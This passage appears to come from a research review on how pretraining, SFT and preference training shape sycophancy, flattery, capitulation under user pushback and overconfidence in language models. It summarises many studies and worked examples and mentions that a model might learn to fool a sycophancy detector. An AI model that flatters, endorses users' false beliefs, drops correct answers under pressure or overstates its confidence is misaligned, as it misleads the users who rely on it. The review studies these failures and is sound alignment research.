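*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) calls the rise of a rare, well-rewarded behaviour "tail reweighting" and warns that it is easy to mistake for a new ability. Researchers can check for this by sampling the starting model many more times. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) did so with 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong when it always chose the most likely token, but got right after reinforcement learning. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the model solved all 29 without that training. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) also found that training with automatically checked rewards mostly preserved the set of questions a model could answer within a fixed number of attempts.

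*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that practical algorithms only approximate the penalized objective. They learn from a limited number of sampled answers, so a phrase that never appears in those answers is never rewarded directly. It can still become more common if it shares weights with phrases that are rewarded. In the experiments of *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), models learned to change course after their own failures, and a success under any rule strengthened one shared mechanism for doing so. If a model's many kinds of praise also share a mechanism, rewarding a common compliment could make an unusual one more likely.

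The multipliers compound over repeated rounds of RLHF if the developer measures each round's penalty from the latest model. At a factor of e² per round, a phrase that starts at one in a million reaches about 55% after seven rounds. Each round can also start from variants that the previous one made common, so training could reach an elaborate form of praise in small steps, much as selection reshaped feathers for flight.

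Some evidence suggests that long training reaches further than a single reweighting of familiar answers. In *KARL* (2026), a model trained for three rounds on multi-step search did better in two attempts than the original model did in sixteen. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined 15 correct solutions to three competition problems that only its trained model could solve, and found that the starting model gave them very low probabilities. Neither result shows that the original model had zero probability of success. For example, a model with a 4% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail sixteen times in a row about half the time.

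### When reward increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the optimum to work out when RLHF makes a model more sycophantic. They consider prompts in which the user expresses a false belief, and measure sycophancy by how often the model endorses it. (Their β is the inverse of the one used here, and the formulas below keep to the earlier convention.) Their first theorem covers any measurable property g of an answer, so it applies equally to opening with a compliment or using the word "definitely":

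change in average g = Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z.

The covariance, taken over the starting model's answers, is the average of the product of g and exp(r/β) minus the product of their averages. It is positive if answers with the property tend to have larger multipliers. In the flattery example, g is 1 for a flattering answer and 0 otherwise. The average product is 0.1 × 7.39 = 0.739, and the product of the averages is 0.1 × 1.639 = 0.164. Dividing the difference, 0.575, by Z = 1.639 gives 0.35, the rise from 10% to 45%.

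For a property that an answer either has or lacks, the change is also proportional to the share of answers that have it times the share that don't. That product is 0.09 when 10% of answers flatter, but only about 0.001 when 0.1% or 99.9% do. RLHF therefore has little to amplify in a model that almost never endorses a user's mistake before RLHF begins.

When training pressure is weak (β is large), agreement becomes more common if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. Under stronger pressure, exceptionally high-scoring answers count for more. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 99 in 100 corrections score 0 and the other scores 5. Agreement has the higher average, 1 against 0.05, and becomes more common when β is 1. But when β is 0.5, the corrections that score 5 get such a large multiplier that agreement becomes less common. Shapira and colleagues prove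 a similar covariance result for best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and returns the one that scores highest.

The analysis relates the difference in average reward between agreeing and correcting answers to raters' preferences, using pairs that contain one answer of each kind. For each pair, it takes the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, then averages over pairs. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters exactly, and the reward model has unlimited data and capacity, this average equals the reward gap. Agreeing answers can therefore win most comparisons and still have a lower average reward. If 95% of agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time and the other 5% win only once in 10,000 comparisons, agreement wins 57% of comparisons overall, yet the average is about −0.08. When the Bradley–Terry model fits raters only roughly, a small bias toward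 agreement can produce a gap that favours correction, but a bias large enough to outweigh the errors still guarantees a gap that favours agreement.

Raters might favor answers that agree with a mistaken user because agreement seems kinder, or because they share the mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second cause is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, as with thumbs-up buttons. Both causes can produce the same reward gap, though only the second involves a false belief by the rater.

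To see how common such gaps are, Shapira and colleagues took questions from sets such as TruthfulQA and TriviaQA and added pressure from the user. In some prompts, the user suggested a wrong answer, such as that muscle turns into fat without exercise. In others, the user challenged the model's first answer with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate. They then scored the answers with three public reward models trained on human preferences, which had roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. On 30–40% of prompts, the answers generated to support the user had the higher average score. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher for the "Are you sure?" prompts.

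The gap also predicted how sycophancy changed under selection. With best-of-N sampling from a different model that had gone through SFT, sycophancy rose with N on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. A version of that model trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the SFT version.

These results support the mechanism, but they don't imply that every RLHF run makes a model more sycophantic on average, because correction still received the higher reward on most prompts. Shapira and colleagues also acknowledge that their two sets of instructions may have produced different styles. The reward models may have rewarded the encouraging or assertive tone of the agreeing answers rather than the agreement itself.

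Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. If m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over agreeing answers and m₀ is the average over correcting ones, the right penalty is β log(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative. In the flattery example, the penalty is 0.5 × log(7.39) = 1, which cancels the one-point advantage and returns the share to 10%. Among models no more sycophantic than the starting one, the penalized optimum is the closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced. They proved this result but did not test the penalty in training. The penalty also requires a reliable detector of agreement, which a model might learn to fool during training.

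The penalty restores the original frequency of agreement, but the form of agreement may still change. Among the remaining agreeing answers, RLHF still favours those with the highest rewards. A model could therefore flatter as often as before but more persuasively. Counting compliments would miss this kind of reshaping, which Gould and Vrba called secondary adaptation.

### The same covariance in biology

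Biologists have a general equation for change in the average value of a trait, which George Price derived. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, presents it as

change in average z = Cov(w, z) + average of (w × Δz),

where z is the trait, w is fitness and Δz is the difference between a parent and its offspring. Fitness here means a type's new share of the population divided by its old share. The first term is the part of the change due to selection, and the second covers everything that alters the trait in transmission.

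In RLHF, the ratio of an answer's new share to its old share is p*(y)/p₀(y) = exp(r/β)/Z. Substituting this ratio for w turns the selection term into Shapira and colleagues' covariance. The second term is zero because an answer is the same string of words before and after training. The mapping from training to selection that Soubki and colleagues proposed is therefore exact for the ideal optimum.

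Fitting the Price equation doesn't show that RLHF closely resembles natural selection. Gardner stresses that the equation follows from definitions alone and predicts nothing until a further theory explains what determines fitness, which in RLHF is the reward. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derives Bayesian updating and the standard methods for training neural networks from the same equation. Pretraining fits it too, since it makes some continuations more probable and others less. Pretraining therefore selects phrases in this very broad sense, but that doesn't settle whether it selects them in the way that gives a trait a function.

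### Selection of flattery and selection for it

A theory of function needs more than a covariance, because it must identify which effect of a phrase explains its spread. In *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (2008), Sober restates a distinction he drew in 1984. There is selection of a trait if individuals with it are fitter on average than those without it, and there is selection for the trait only if having it causes them to survive and reproduce better. Sober's best-known illustration is a toy that sorts balls through holes of different sizes. *On Several Misuses of Sober's Selection for/Selection of Distinction* (Artiga, 2011) describes a version in which all the small balls are red and only they reach the bottom. This is selection of red balls but selection for smallness only, because a small blue ball would have fallen through and a large red one would not.

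Flattery could spread the way redness does in the toy. In the next example, raters give clear answers 1 point and ignore compliments. Compliments happen to accompany clear answers more often than unclear ones, and β is again 0.5.

| Answer | Starting share | Reward | Share after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, with compliment | 8% | 1 | 15.5% |
| Clear, no compliment | 36% | 1 | 69.8% |
| Unclear, with compliment | 2% | 0 | 0.5% |
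| Unclear, no compliment | 54% | 0 | 14.2% |

Compliments rise from 10% to 16% of answers. Their covariance with the multiplier is positive, and answers with a compliment score 0.8 on average against 0.4 for the rest, so the mean-gap condition also holds. But compliments don't affect the reward, since a clear answer scores 1 and an unclear one scores 0 with or without a compliment. Among clear answers, 18% contain a compliment both before and after training. On a selected-effects theory, the compliment has therefore not acquired the function of winning approval, let alone of misleading anyone.

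The reward model can reward a phrase that raters ignored. If it measures clarity poorly, it may learn from the raters' choices that compliments go with preferred answers, and add points for the compliment itself. Deleting the compliment would then lower the reward model's score but not the raters', and RLHF would select for compliments even though they had not influenced any rater. Researchers who delete compliments to test their effect therefore need to test both versions of each answer on raters as well as on the reward model.

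Even when a compliment causes approval, it may do so because it is pleasant or because the rater believes it. Artiga explains that Sober's test can decide between two properties only if each can occur without the other. No ball can be red without being coloured, so it makes no sense to ask which of those properties mattered. Pleasing and misleading can each occur without the other, so the test applies to them. One way to carry it out is to compare ordinary raters with informed ones.

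## Measurements across training stages

Researchers can check whether training on rater approval changed how often a model uses a phrase by giving the same test to checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved before and after each phase of training. It helps to know this before asking why raters approve of the phrase.

The first results conflicted. In 2022, Perez and colleagues asked Anthropic's models questions on which the user had already stated an opinion. Large pretrained models tended to side with the user, and RLHF made this neither more nor less common. In 2023, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist repeated part of the test with OpenAI's base models and found little or no sycophancy. Only OpenAI's later, instruction-tuned models clearly agreed with users. In another 2023 study, large base versions of Google's PaLM were sycophantic, and instruction tuning made them more so.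 Yao, Parihar and colleagues review all three findings in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026).

Newer studies use models such as OLMo and Tülu 3, whose developers publish checkpoints. Preference training for these models mostly uses direct preference optimization (DPO), and other language models judged many of the answer pairs. The studies are therefore better evidence about preference training in general than about the approval of human raters.

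### What each pattern would mean

Suppose that after each training stage, a researcher counts how often a model opens its replies with a compliment. The invented figures below show four possible results.

| Base model | After SFT | After preference training | Most natural reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 45% | Preference training co-opted an existing habit |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | The habit persisted, with or without help from approval |
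| Almost 0% | Almost 0% | 45% | Preference training in effect invented the habit |
| Almost 0% | 45% | 45% | The model picked up the habit from example answers |

If the rate of compliments stays at 10% across all training stages, only the record of rewards can show whether rater approval preserved the habit. Even if the rate rises during preference training, compliments could have become more common because they accompanied some other trait that was rewarded.

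SFT complicates the account in which a model learns the phrasing in pretraining and preference training then co-opts it. Preference training could also co-opt flattery that the model learned from SFT examples, but that flattery would reflect the habits of the people or models who wrote the examples rather than human text at large.

### Agreement and reassurance

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B after each training phase, using three published benchmarks. SycEval follows a model's answers to mathematical and medical questions with increasingly elaborate rebuttals and measures how often the model gives up a correct answer for a wrong one. In the opinion test from Perez and colleagues, the user describes their background and beliefs, then asks which of two positions the model supports, so 50% would be neutral. ELEPHANT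 measures "social sycophancy" in replies to people who want advice or ask whether they have behaved badly. Another language model judges whether the reply validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance or accepts a premise it should have questioned.

| Test | Model | Base | SFT | Preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
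| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

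Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. After SFT, every model already scored at least 92% as high as it would after preference training. Yang and colleagues conclude that pretraining and SFT establish most of a model's sycophancy.

ELEPHANT comes closest to measuring flattery and reassurance, and SFT changed its scores by far the most of any training stage. Emotional validation and indirectness rose sharply at SFT in all three model families, while the base models already tended to accept a user's premise. The models therefore seem to have learned reassurance from example answers and kept their acceptance of premises from pretraining.

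Tülu 3's agreement with opinions is the best candidate for co-option in the table. It was already above the neutral level in the base model, and DPO raised it 7.2 points above its level after SFT, mostly on philosophical questions, where SFT had hardly changed it. But OLMo 3's largest rise on the same test after pretraining, 11.7 points, came after preference training, in the phase that rewards verifiable answers. Rater approval cannot easily explain that rise.

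Comparing only the base model with the SFT model can also hide an increase during SFT. SmolLM3's SycEval score was 65.9% for the base model and 24.5% after a mid-training phase between pretraining and SFT. SFT then more than doubled the score, but it remained below the base model's.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that frontier models wrote a sizable part of the SFT data, and that those models had already been through preference training. Rater approval may therefore have shaped the flattery in the example answers before OLMo 3 or Tülu 3 was trained on them. A stage-by-stage comparison would then attribute to SFT flattery that raters had selected in another company's model. As a first check, Yang and colleagues used the models' internal activity to score a Stanford collection of human preferences for sycophancy, and it scored lower than both the SFT data and the preference data. This result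 is weak evidence about the frontier models, whose training data only their developers can examine.

### Deferring to a claim and abandoning an answer

Yao and colleagues suspected that earlier studies disagreed partly because they measured different behaviours. They tested 13 checkpoints with 7 or 8 billion parameters, drawn from OLMo-2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, on multiple-choice questions. In one test, they put a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" before the question and recorded the probability the model gave to each answer letter.

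Whether such a sentence changes the answer depends on how sure the model was to begin with. Yao and colleagues therefore measured the lead of the model's own answer over the suggested one,

lead = log(probability of own answer / probability of suggested answer),

and the push, which is how much the sentence reduces that lead. Suppose a model gives its own answer 80% and B 10%, a lead of log 8, or about 2.1. After the user suggests B, the figures are 60% and 30%, so the lead has fallen to log 2, or 0.7, and the push is 1.4. The answer hasn't changed. The same push would have changed the answer of a model that started at 50% and 25%, because its lead was only 0.7.

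Every base model already deferred to suggestions in this sense, and gave more weight to some sources than others. A professor's statement had a larger push than one from a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". Yao and colleagues made ten such comparisons on four sets of questions for each pair of a base model and its released descendant. The two models agreed on which source had the larger push in 196 of 200 cases. But much of the push did not come from trust in the source, since merely mentioning an option, as in "One of the listed options is B", produced between half and all of the effect of the professor's statement.

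In the base models, a professor's or user's opinion added about one unit of push beyond the effect of a mere mention. In the released models, it added two to four units in OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but the effect hardly changed in Llama 3.1 and its descendants. Post-training therefore amplified an existing disposition in three families, as co-option requires. Where developers published only a base model and a released one, the comparison can't show which phase of post-training caused the change.

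Results differed when the user objected after the model had answered. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models that researchers could test mostly kept their correct answers, and almost always did when their confidence had been high. Released models abandoned more than half of their low-confidence answers and 6–52% of the fifth of answers with the highest confidence. When the user's reply named another answer, post-trained models switched to it on 61–100% of questions, compared with 12–52% when the same sentence came before the question.

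Yao and colleagues conclude that capitulation in conversation first arises in post-training and is not an amplified habit of base models. But this doesn't show that training for rater approval created it. Tülu 3 capitulated most after SFT, and DPO then reduced the behavior. In OLMo-2, capitulation increased in every phase, starting with SFT.

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, reached a different conclusion about base models after testing 741 checkpoints, 504 of them taken during pretraining, from 30 model lineages. They showed each model a short moral account, such as one by a person who put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy, and inserted a verdict of "wrong" or "acceptable" as the assistant's reply. The user then stated an opinion, challenged the verdict or made a neutral remark, and the model gave a second verdict. They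 measured capitulation as how much more often the model dropped the inserted verdict under pressure than after the neutral remark.

In the base version of OLMo-3 7B, an opposing opinion made the model 54 percentage points more likely to change its verdict than the neutral remark did. In most lineages, both capitulation and deference to the user's opinion were present before post-training. Across 29 lineages, capitulation rose or fell by a median of only 11 points between the base and final models.

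Part of the disagreement probably comes from who gave the first answer. Yao and colleagues tested whether a model abandons its own correct answer, and base models kept theirs. Huang and Cai planted a verdict that the model may never have favoured and so would be less likely to keep. They also tested the effect of a neutral remark. At the end of its first pretraining stage, OLMo-3 7B changed its verdict 46% of the time after that remark alone. Tests without a neutral remark can't separate unstable answers from sycophancy, so high SycEval scores in base models may partly reflect instability.

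The base models are also not purely products of human text. Capitulation in OLMo-3 7B rose from 24 to 59 points within 2,000 steps of mid-training, just when its developers introduced data that included instructions and responses. In Apertus v1 8B, an open multilingual model, capitulation stayed low throughout pretraining and rose from 10 to 27 points at SFT. Both rises coincided with training on examples of following instructions, although Apertus had seen some such text earlier without a comparable rise. K2-Horizon 3.7B already capitulated at its earliest published checkpoint.

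In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave five model families seven kinds of misleading cue, including a suggested answer, irrelevant facts and worked examples with wrong labels. Four base models followed the cues at most 4% as often as their post-trained versions did, but Qwen2.5's base model followed them about one and a half times as often as its post-trained version. This may be because Qwen's developers had used earlier instruction-tuned models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it.

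The results for the other four families are harder to reconcile with those of Yao and colleagues, even though the two studies share several models. Yao and colleagues found that a suggestion before the question changed base models' answers more often than those of the post-trained versions, which had larger leads. Gupta and colleagues found the opposite. In OLMo-2, for example, the share of correct answers that a cue overturned rose from 5.3% in the base model to 57.7% after SFT. Yao and colleagues' distinction between push and changed answers can't explain this disagreement, because both findings are about changed answers. The mix of cues might explain it. Most of the seven cues aren't a plain claim by the user, and one is a fake earlier answer by the assistant, which OLMo-2 followed about 99% of the time after post-training. Running both sets of prompts on the same checkpoints would test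 this explanation.

### A rise that nobody's approval explains

The largest reported effect of preference training comes from *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. Blank and colleagues challenged models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model had answered correctly. OLMo-3 7B switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. The rate stayed about the same after subsequent training on verifiable answers.

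Yang and colleagues' SycEval figures for OLMo 3 rise much less over the same phase, from 60.5% to 63.8%. SycEval puts the model under far more pressure, with rebuttals that claim authority, give reasons and finally cite sources, so a model that already gives way to most of them has less room to get worse. Both tests show that DPO slightly reduced capitulation in Tülu 3, and Yao and colleagues report the same.

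The training data suggest that co-option by approval did not cause the rise from 12% to 32%, although the rise alone would fit that explanation. Blank and colleagues found no examples in the data of an assistant giving in to a user's false objection. The preferred answers agreed with the user's stance slightly less often than the rejected ones (5.9% against 6.4%). When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the preferred answer only 10.6% of the time.

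The cause was which models had written the answers. In half of the main data, Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred answer and Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. Qwen3-32B was 22.5 times as likely as Qwen3-0.6B to capitulate on the same test. DPO rewards a model for becoming more like the writer of the preferred answers and less like the writer of the rejected ones, so the trained model acquired the larger model's tendency to capitulate along with its other traits. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels in this part of the data, the trained model capitulated only 0.6% of the time, compared with 35% with the original labels. Across 15 pairs of writers from three model families, the logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' capitulation rates explained about three-quarters of the variation in capitulation among the trained models.

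In Sober's terms, this was selection of capitulation without selection for it. Shapira and colleagues showed that preference training amplifies agreement when agreeing answers receive higher rewards, but here agreement rose even though the data showed no general preference for it. Comparing checkpoints could not have distinguished these two cases.

### Where a model gives way

After further training, a model can capitulate as often as before but on different questions. For each of 240 moral accounts, Huang and Cai recorded how much the user's pressure changed the model's verdict. They then measured how well the pattern of changes at an earlier checkpoint predicted the pattern in the released model, beyond what the model's answers without pressure already predicted. A score of 1 means that the earlier pattern removes all the remaining prediction error, and 0 means that it removes none.

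In the six main comparisons, base models scored at most 0.15 on predicting the pattern under a stated opinion. The released models' own DPO checkpoints scored between 0.85 and 0.98, and other models trained from the same base scored at most 0.44. In the peanut story, an opposing opinion raised the chance of a changed verdict from 12% to 94% in Hermes-3, but only from 49% to 60% in Meta's own instruction-tuned model, though both were trained from Llama 3.1 8B.

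SFT accounts for part of the change. When Huang and Cai combined all their forms of pressure, the SFT checkpoints of two OLMo-3 7B models scored 0.89 and 0.53, and after DPO both scored above 0.9. Five other versions, trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, kept much more of the base model's pattern, with scores from 0.33 to 0.94.

These results weaken the case for simple retention. If the trait is a disposition to agree in a certain kind of context, a model that now agrees in different contexts has changed, even if its average rate of agreement hasn't. The change could be what Gould and Vrba called secondary adaptation, or it could be a side effect of altering weights that many behaviours share. Researchers could distinguish the two by checking whether models began to yield to users on the questions where yielding had earned higher rewards.

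### Sycophancy in the models' internal activity

The behavioural tests do not show whether post-training uses something the base model had already learned. Researchers can investigate this with persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity associated with traits such as sycophancy. To find the vector for sycophancy, they have the model write text as a sycophantic character and as an opposite character, average its activity over each set of texts, and subtract the second average from the first. Adding a multiple of this vector to the model's activity while it writes should make the new text more sycophantic.

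In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extracted persona vectors for sycophancy, evil, impoliteness and humour from 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Vectors from early checkpoints still steered the finished assistant after SFT, DPO and training on verifiable answers. The main results also held in Apertus 8B, whose earliest available checkpoint came 1.4% of the way through pretraining.

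This is good evidence that post-training didn't have to build a representation of sycophancy from nothing. It fits the account by Marks and colleagues, in which post-training selects among characters that a model learned to represent from human text. The early representation was rough, since the cosine similarity between the first usable vectors and those at the end of pretraining was only about 0.3, where 1 means the same direction. Steering also shows only what a direction can do when it is amplified, not that the assistant relies on it when it flatters someone without being steered.

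Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that adding the sycophancy vector had less effect after DPO, and concluded that post-training only "tunes its volume". Blank and colleagues found that capitulation rose in the same model at the same phase. The two findings are compatible, because a model can become harder to steer towards a generally sycophantic character while becoming quicker to drop an answer when challenged. Blank and colleagues also cite research in which sycophantic agreement and flattery had independent directions, so even a complete explanation of agreement might not explain flattery such as "What a brilliant question".

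In the text used for the vectors, base checkpoints of OLMo-3 and Apertus rarely validated anyone's emotions when writing as sycophantic characters, though this may partly reflect the prompts. In the ELEPHANT results, emotional validation was the behavior that rose sharply at SFT.

Gupta and colleagues looked for a more specific pattern, the difference in activity between questions on which a model follows a misleading cue and questions on which it resists. In four of the base models, the pattern was weak and its direction was almost unrelated to that in the post-trained versions, with average cosine similarities of 0.04–0.10. In OLMo-2, most of the final pattern was in place after SFT, at a similarity of 0.83. These results may be compatible with the persona vectors if a model learns what sycophantic people are like during pretraining and when to act like them during post-training. Post-training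 would then co-opt an old representation for a new setting, but much of this would happen during SFT.

Yang and colleagues ran samples of the training data through each final model and measured how strongly the text activated a sycophancy direction. On average, preference data scored about the same as SFT data in SmolLM3, higher in OLMo 3, and lower in Tülu 3. The four highest-scoring datasets in every family were SFT datasets, and training used 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples as preference examples.

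The difference in volume is weaker evidence than it looks, because in preference training a model learns from the contrast between two answers. A small set of pairs could have a large effect if the preferred answer was consistently the more sycophantic one. In all three families, preferred answers activated the direction more strongly on average than rejected ones. The data may therefore have favoured sycophancy during preference training, even though most benchmark scores hardly rose.

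### Politeness during preference training

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Inside you are many wolves*, tracked the balance between honesty and kindness during preference training. They used a cognitive model that psychologists had developed to explain polite speech in people. A speaker has to tell a baker what they thought of a cake, and chooses among phrases such as "amazing" and "not terrible". The total utility of a phrase is

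U = ω₁ × informational utility + ω₂ × social utility + ω₃ × presentational utility.

A phrase has high informational utility if it lets the listener work out the speaker's real opinion, and high social utility if it leads the listener to think the cake was good. It has high presentational utility if it makes the speaker seem to strike a particular balance between honesty and kindness. The probability of a phrase with utility U is proportional to exp(αU), so if α is 4, a phrase with 0.5 more utility is about 7.4 times (e²) as likely. People who want to be both honest and kind tend to call a one-star cake "not amazing", which spares the baker's feelings without praising the cake.

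Murthy and colleagues estimated these weights from the phrases that language models chose. They trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on two preference datasets, with either DPO or conventional reinforcement learning, and tested checkpoints during training. The weights changed most in the first quarter of preference training. Anthropic's dataset of human preferences generally led to a higher weight on kindness than UltraFeedback, whose feedback is synthetic. This fits the idea that human raters favour pleasing phrases, but Anthropic's dataset also emphasises harmlessness, so the source of the feedback isn't the only difference between the datasets.

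The choice of starting model seemed to matter more than the dataset or training method. Murthy and colleagues link this partly to pretraining, but their experiment can't separate pretraining from later influences, because both starting models were already instruction-tuned and then had another round of SFT on the preferred answers. The experiment does show that preference training can quickly change the balance in a model that can already produce polite answers. The fitted weights also gave no strong sign of sycophancy, which Murthy and colleagues would expect to appear as an emphasis on seeming kind, with little weight on information or the listener's feelings.

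### Confidence before and after post-training

A model's confidence appears both in the probabilities it assigns to possible answers and in the words it writes. Its probabilities are well calibrated if, for example, answers it assigns a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time. *Expected calibration error* measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so 0 means perfect calibration.

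According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but instruction tuning and RLHF worsen their calibration even when accuracy improves. Yao and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this. After post-training, a model's preferred answer led the runner-up by about two to twenty times as much as before. The released models typically gave their preferred answer a probability between 89% and 100%, well above their accuracy.

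Rater approval can't be the whole explanation for overconfidence, because SFT also makes models overconfident. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) followed the Tülu 3 lineage and kept answers to about three tokens at every stage so that longer answers couldn't distort the comparison. Confident errors rose from 63 (0.28%) in the base model to 258 (1.16%) after SFT. The probabilities became still more concentrated in the later stages.

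SFT can also repair calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-4B on the same benchmark tasks using SFT, reinforcement learning or DPO. The calibration error was 0.034 after SFT and 0.135 after reinforcement learning, and DPO's results were similar to those of reinforcement learning. But Qwen3-4B had already been through reinforcement learning, and the SFT covered the kinds of question on the test, whereas Tülu 3's SFT turned a base model into a general assistant. SFT's effect on confidence evidently depends on the training data and the starting model.

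The effect of reinforcement learning depends on when one measures confidence. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) found that reinforcement learning left a reasoning model poorly calibrated before it began to reason, but made the model's confidence in its finished reasoning the most useful for picking out reliable answers. Training and testing can encourage overconfidence even without raters. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* notes that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model that always guesses will score at least as well as one that admits ignorance.

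None of this shows how often a model writes "definitely", since a model can give B a probability of 99% and still write "I think it's B". Models that state their confidence in words also tend to overstate it, and *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites the suggestion that they may be imitating how people express uncertainty. If so, some confident phrasing comes from pretraining.

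Human text doesn't seem to favour confident phrasing in answers. *Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, 2023) analysed a popular pretraining dataset and found that people on question-and-answer websites tended to express uncertainty in answers and certainty in questions. A base model that imitates these sites should therefore hedge when it answers.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that the base and SFT models in OpenAI's GPT-3 family used more hedges, such as "I think it's", than expressions of certainty, while the RLHF model did the reverse. A public reward model also penalised hedges. The confident wording existed before RLHF, and RLHF seems to have made it more common in a place where people used it less. This is much closer to co-option than most of the results for sycophancy, where SFT had often made the larger change. However, it is a narrow basis for a general claim, because the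 study could separate the effects of SFT and RLHF only in GPT-3. It found the same reversal in LLaMA-2, but there it compared only the base models with versions that had been through both stages.

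## What raters reward, and whether they are misled

In GPT-3, definite wording became more common than hedging at the stage when raters' preferences were introduced into training. Raters could have favoured "The answer is definitely X" because it misled them into thinking that X was right, because they were tired of hedges, or because the wording appeared mostly in answers that were better anyway. Praise can likewise win approval by giving people a false belief, which would make it deceptive, by pleasing them whether or not they believe it, or by accompanying better content.

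When raters prefer one of two answers that differ only in phrasing, better content can't explain their preference. The phrasing may have misled them, or they may simply have liked it. Distinguishing these explanations requires raters who know the truth, or at least a comparison between raters who differ in what they can check or in whether the praise is meant for them.

### Agreement in preference data

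*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a regression estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning with the others held equal. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently one of the most predictive features. But no single feature changed the chance by more than about 6 percentage points, and truthful answers also did better. The regression separates agreement from better content only as far as GPT-4's labels captured the content, and it doesn't measure whether raters believed the answers they chose.

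Agreeing with a user is often correct, so raters may prefer it for good reason. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore had a language model judge whether each user's claim was valid and how much each answer agreed with it. They did this for HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. In Chatbot Arena, visitors to a public website vote on competing answers, and in Community Alignment, annotators from five countries choose among four answers. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often raters preferred the answer that agreed more with the user than the one that agreed less.

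| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Overall, raters slightly preferred the more agreeable answer. Leaving out ties, it won about 59% of comparisons in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. In HH-RLHF, the preference was much stronger for valid factual claims than for invalid moral ones, which suggests that the agreeable answer won partly because it was better.

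Better content can't easily explain the 23.4 points for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena. Its voters are users rating answers to their own prompts, so they may believe the mistaken claim and also enjoy having someone take their side. The contrast with Community Alignment fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture about people who rate answers to their own prompts, but the datasets also differ in their prompts, answers and instructions to raters. None of the datasets records what raters believed.

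Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that even a dataset full of valid claims may teach a model a general link between agreement and reward. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found signs of such a link in five public reward models. They kept only questions on which a reward model scored the right answer highest, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models then favoured the suggested answer on 24–63% of questions, depending on the model. Fein and colleagues tried to remove this bias by deleting one direction from the models' internal activity, but they couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without losing some agreement with right ones or causing some other problem. One would expect this if agreement had often accompanied good answers in the training data.

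### Praise with the content held nearly fixed

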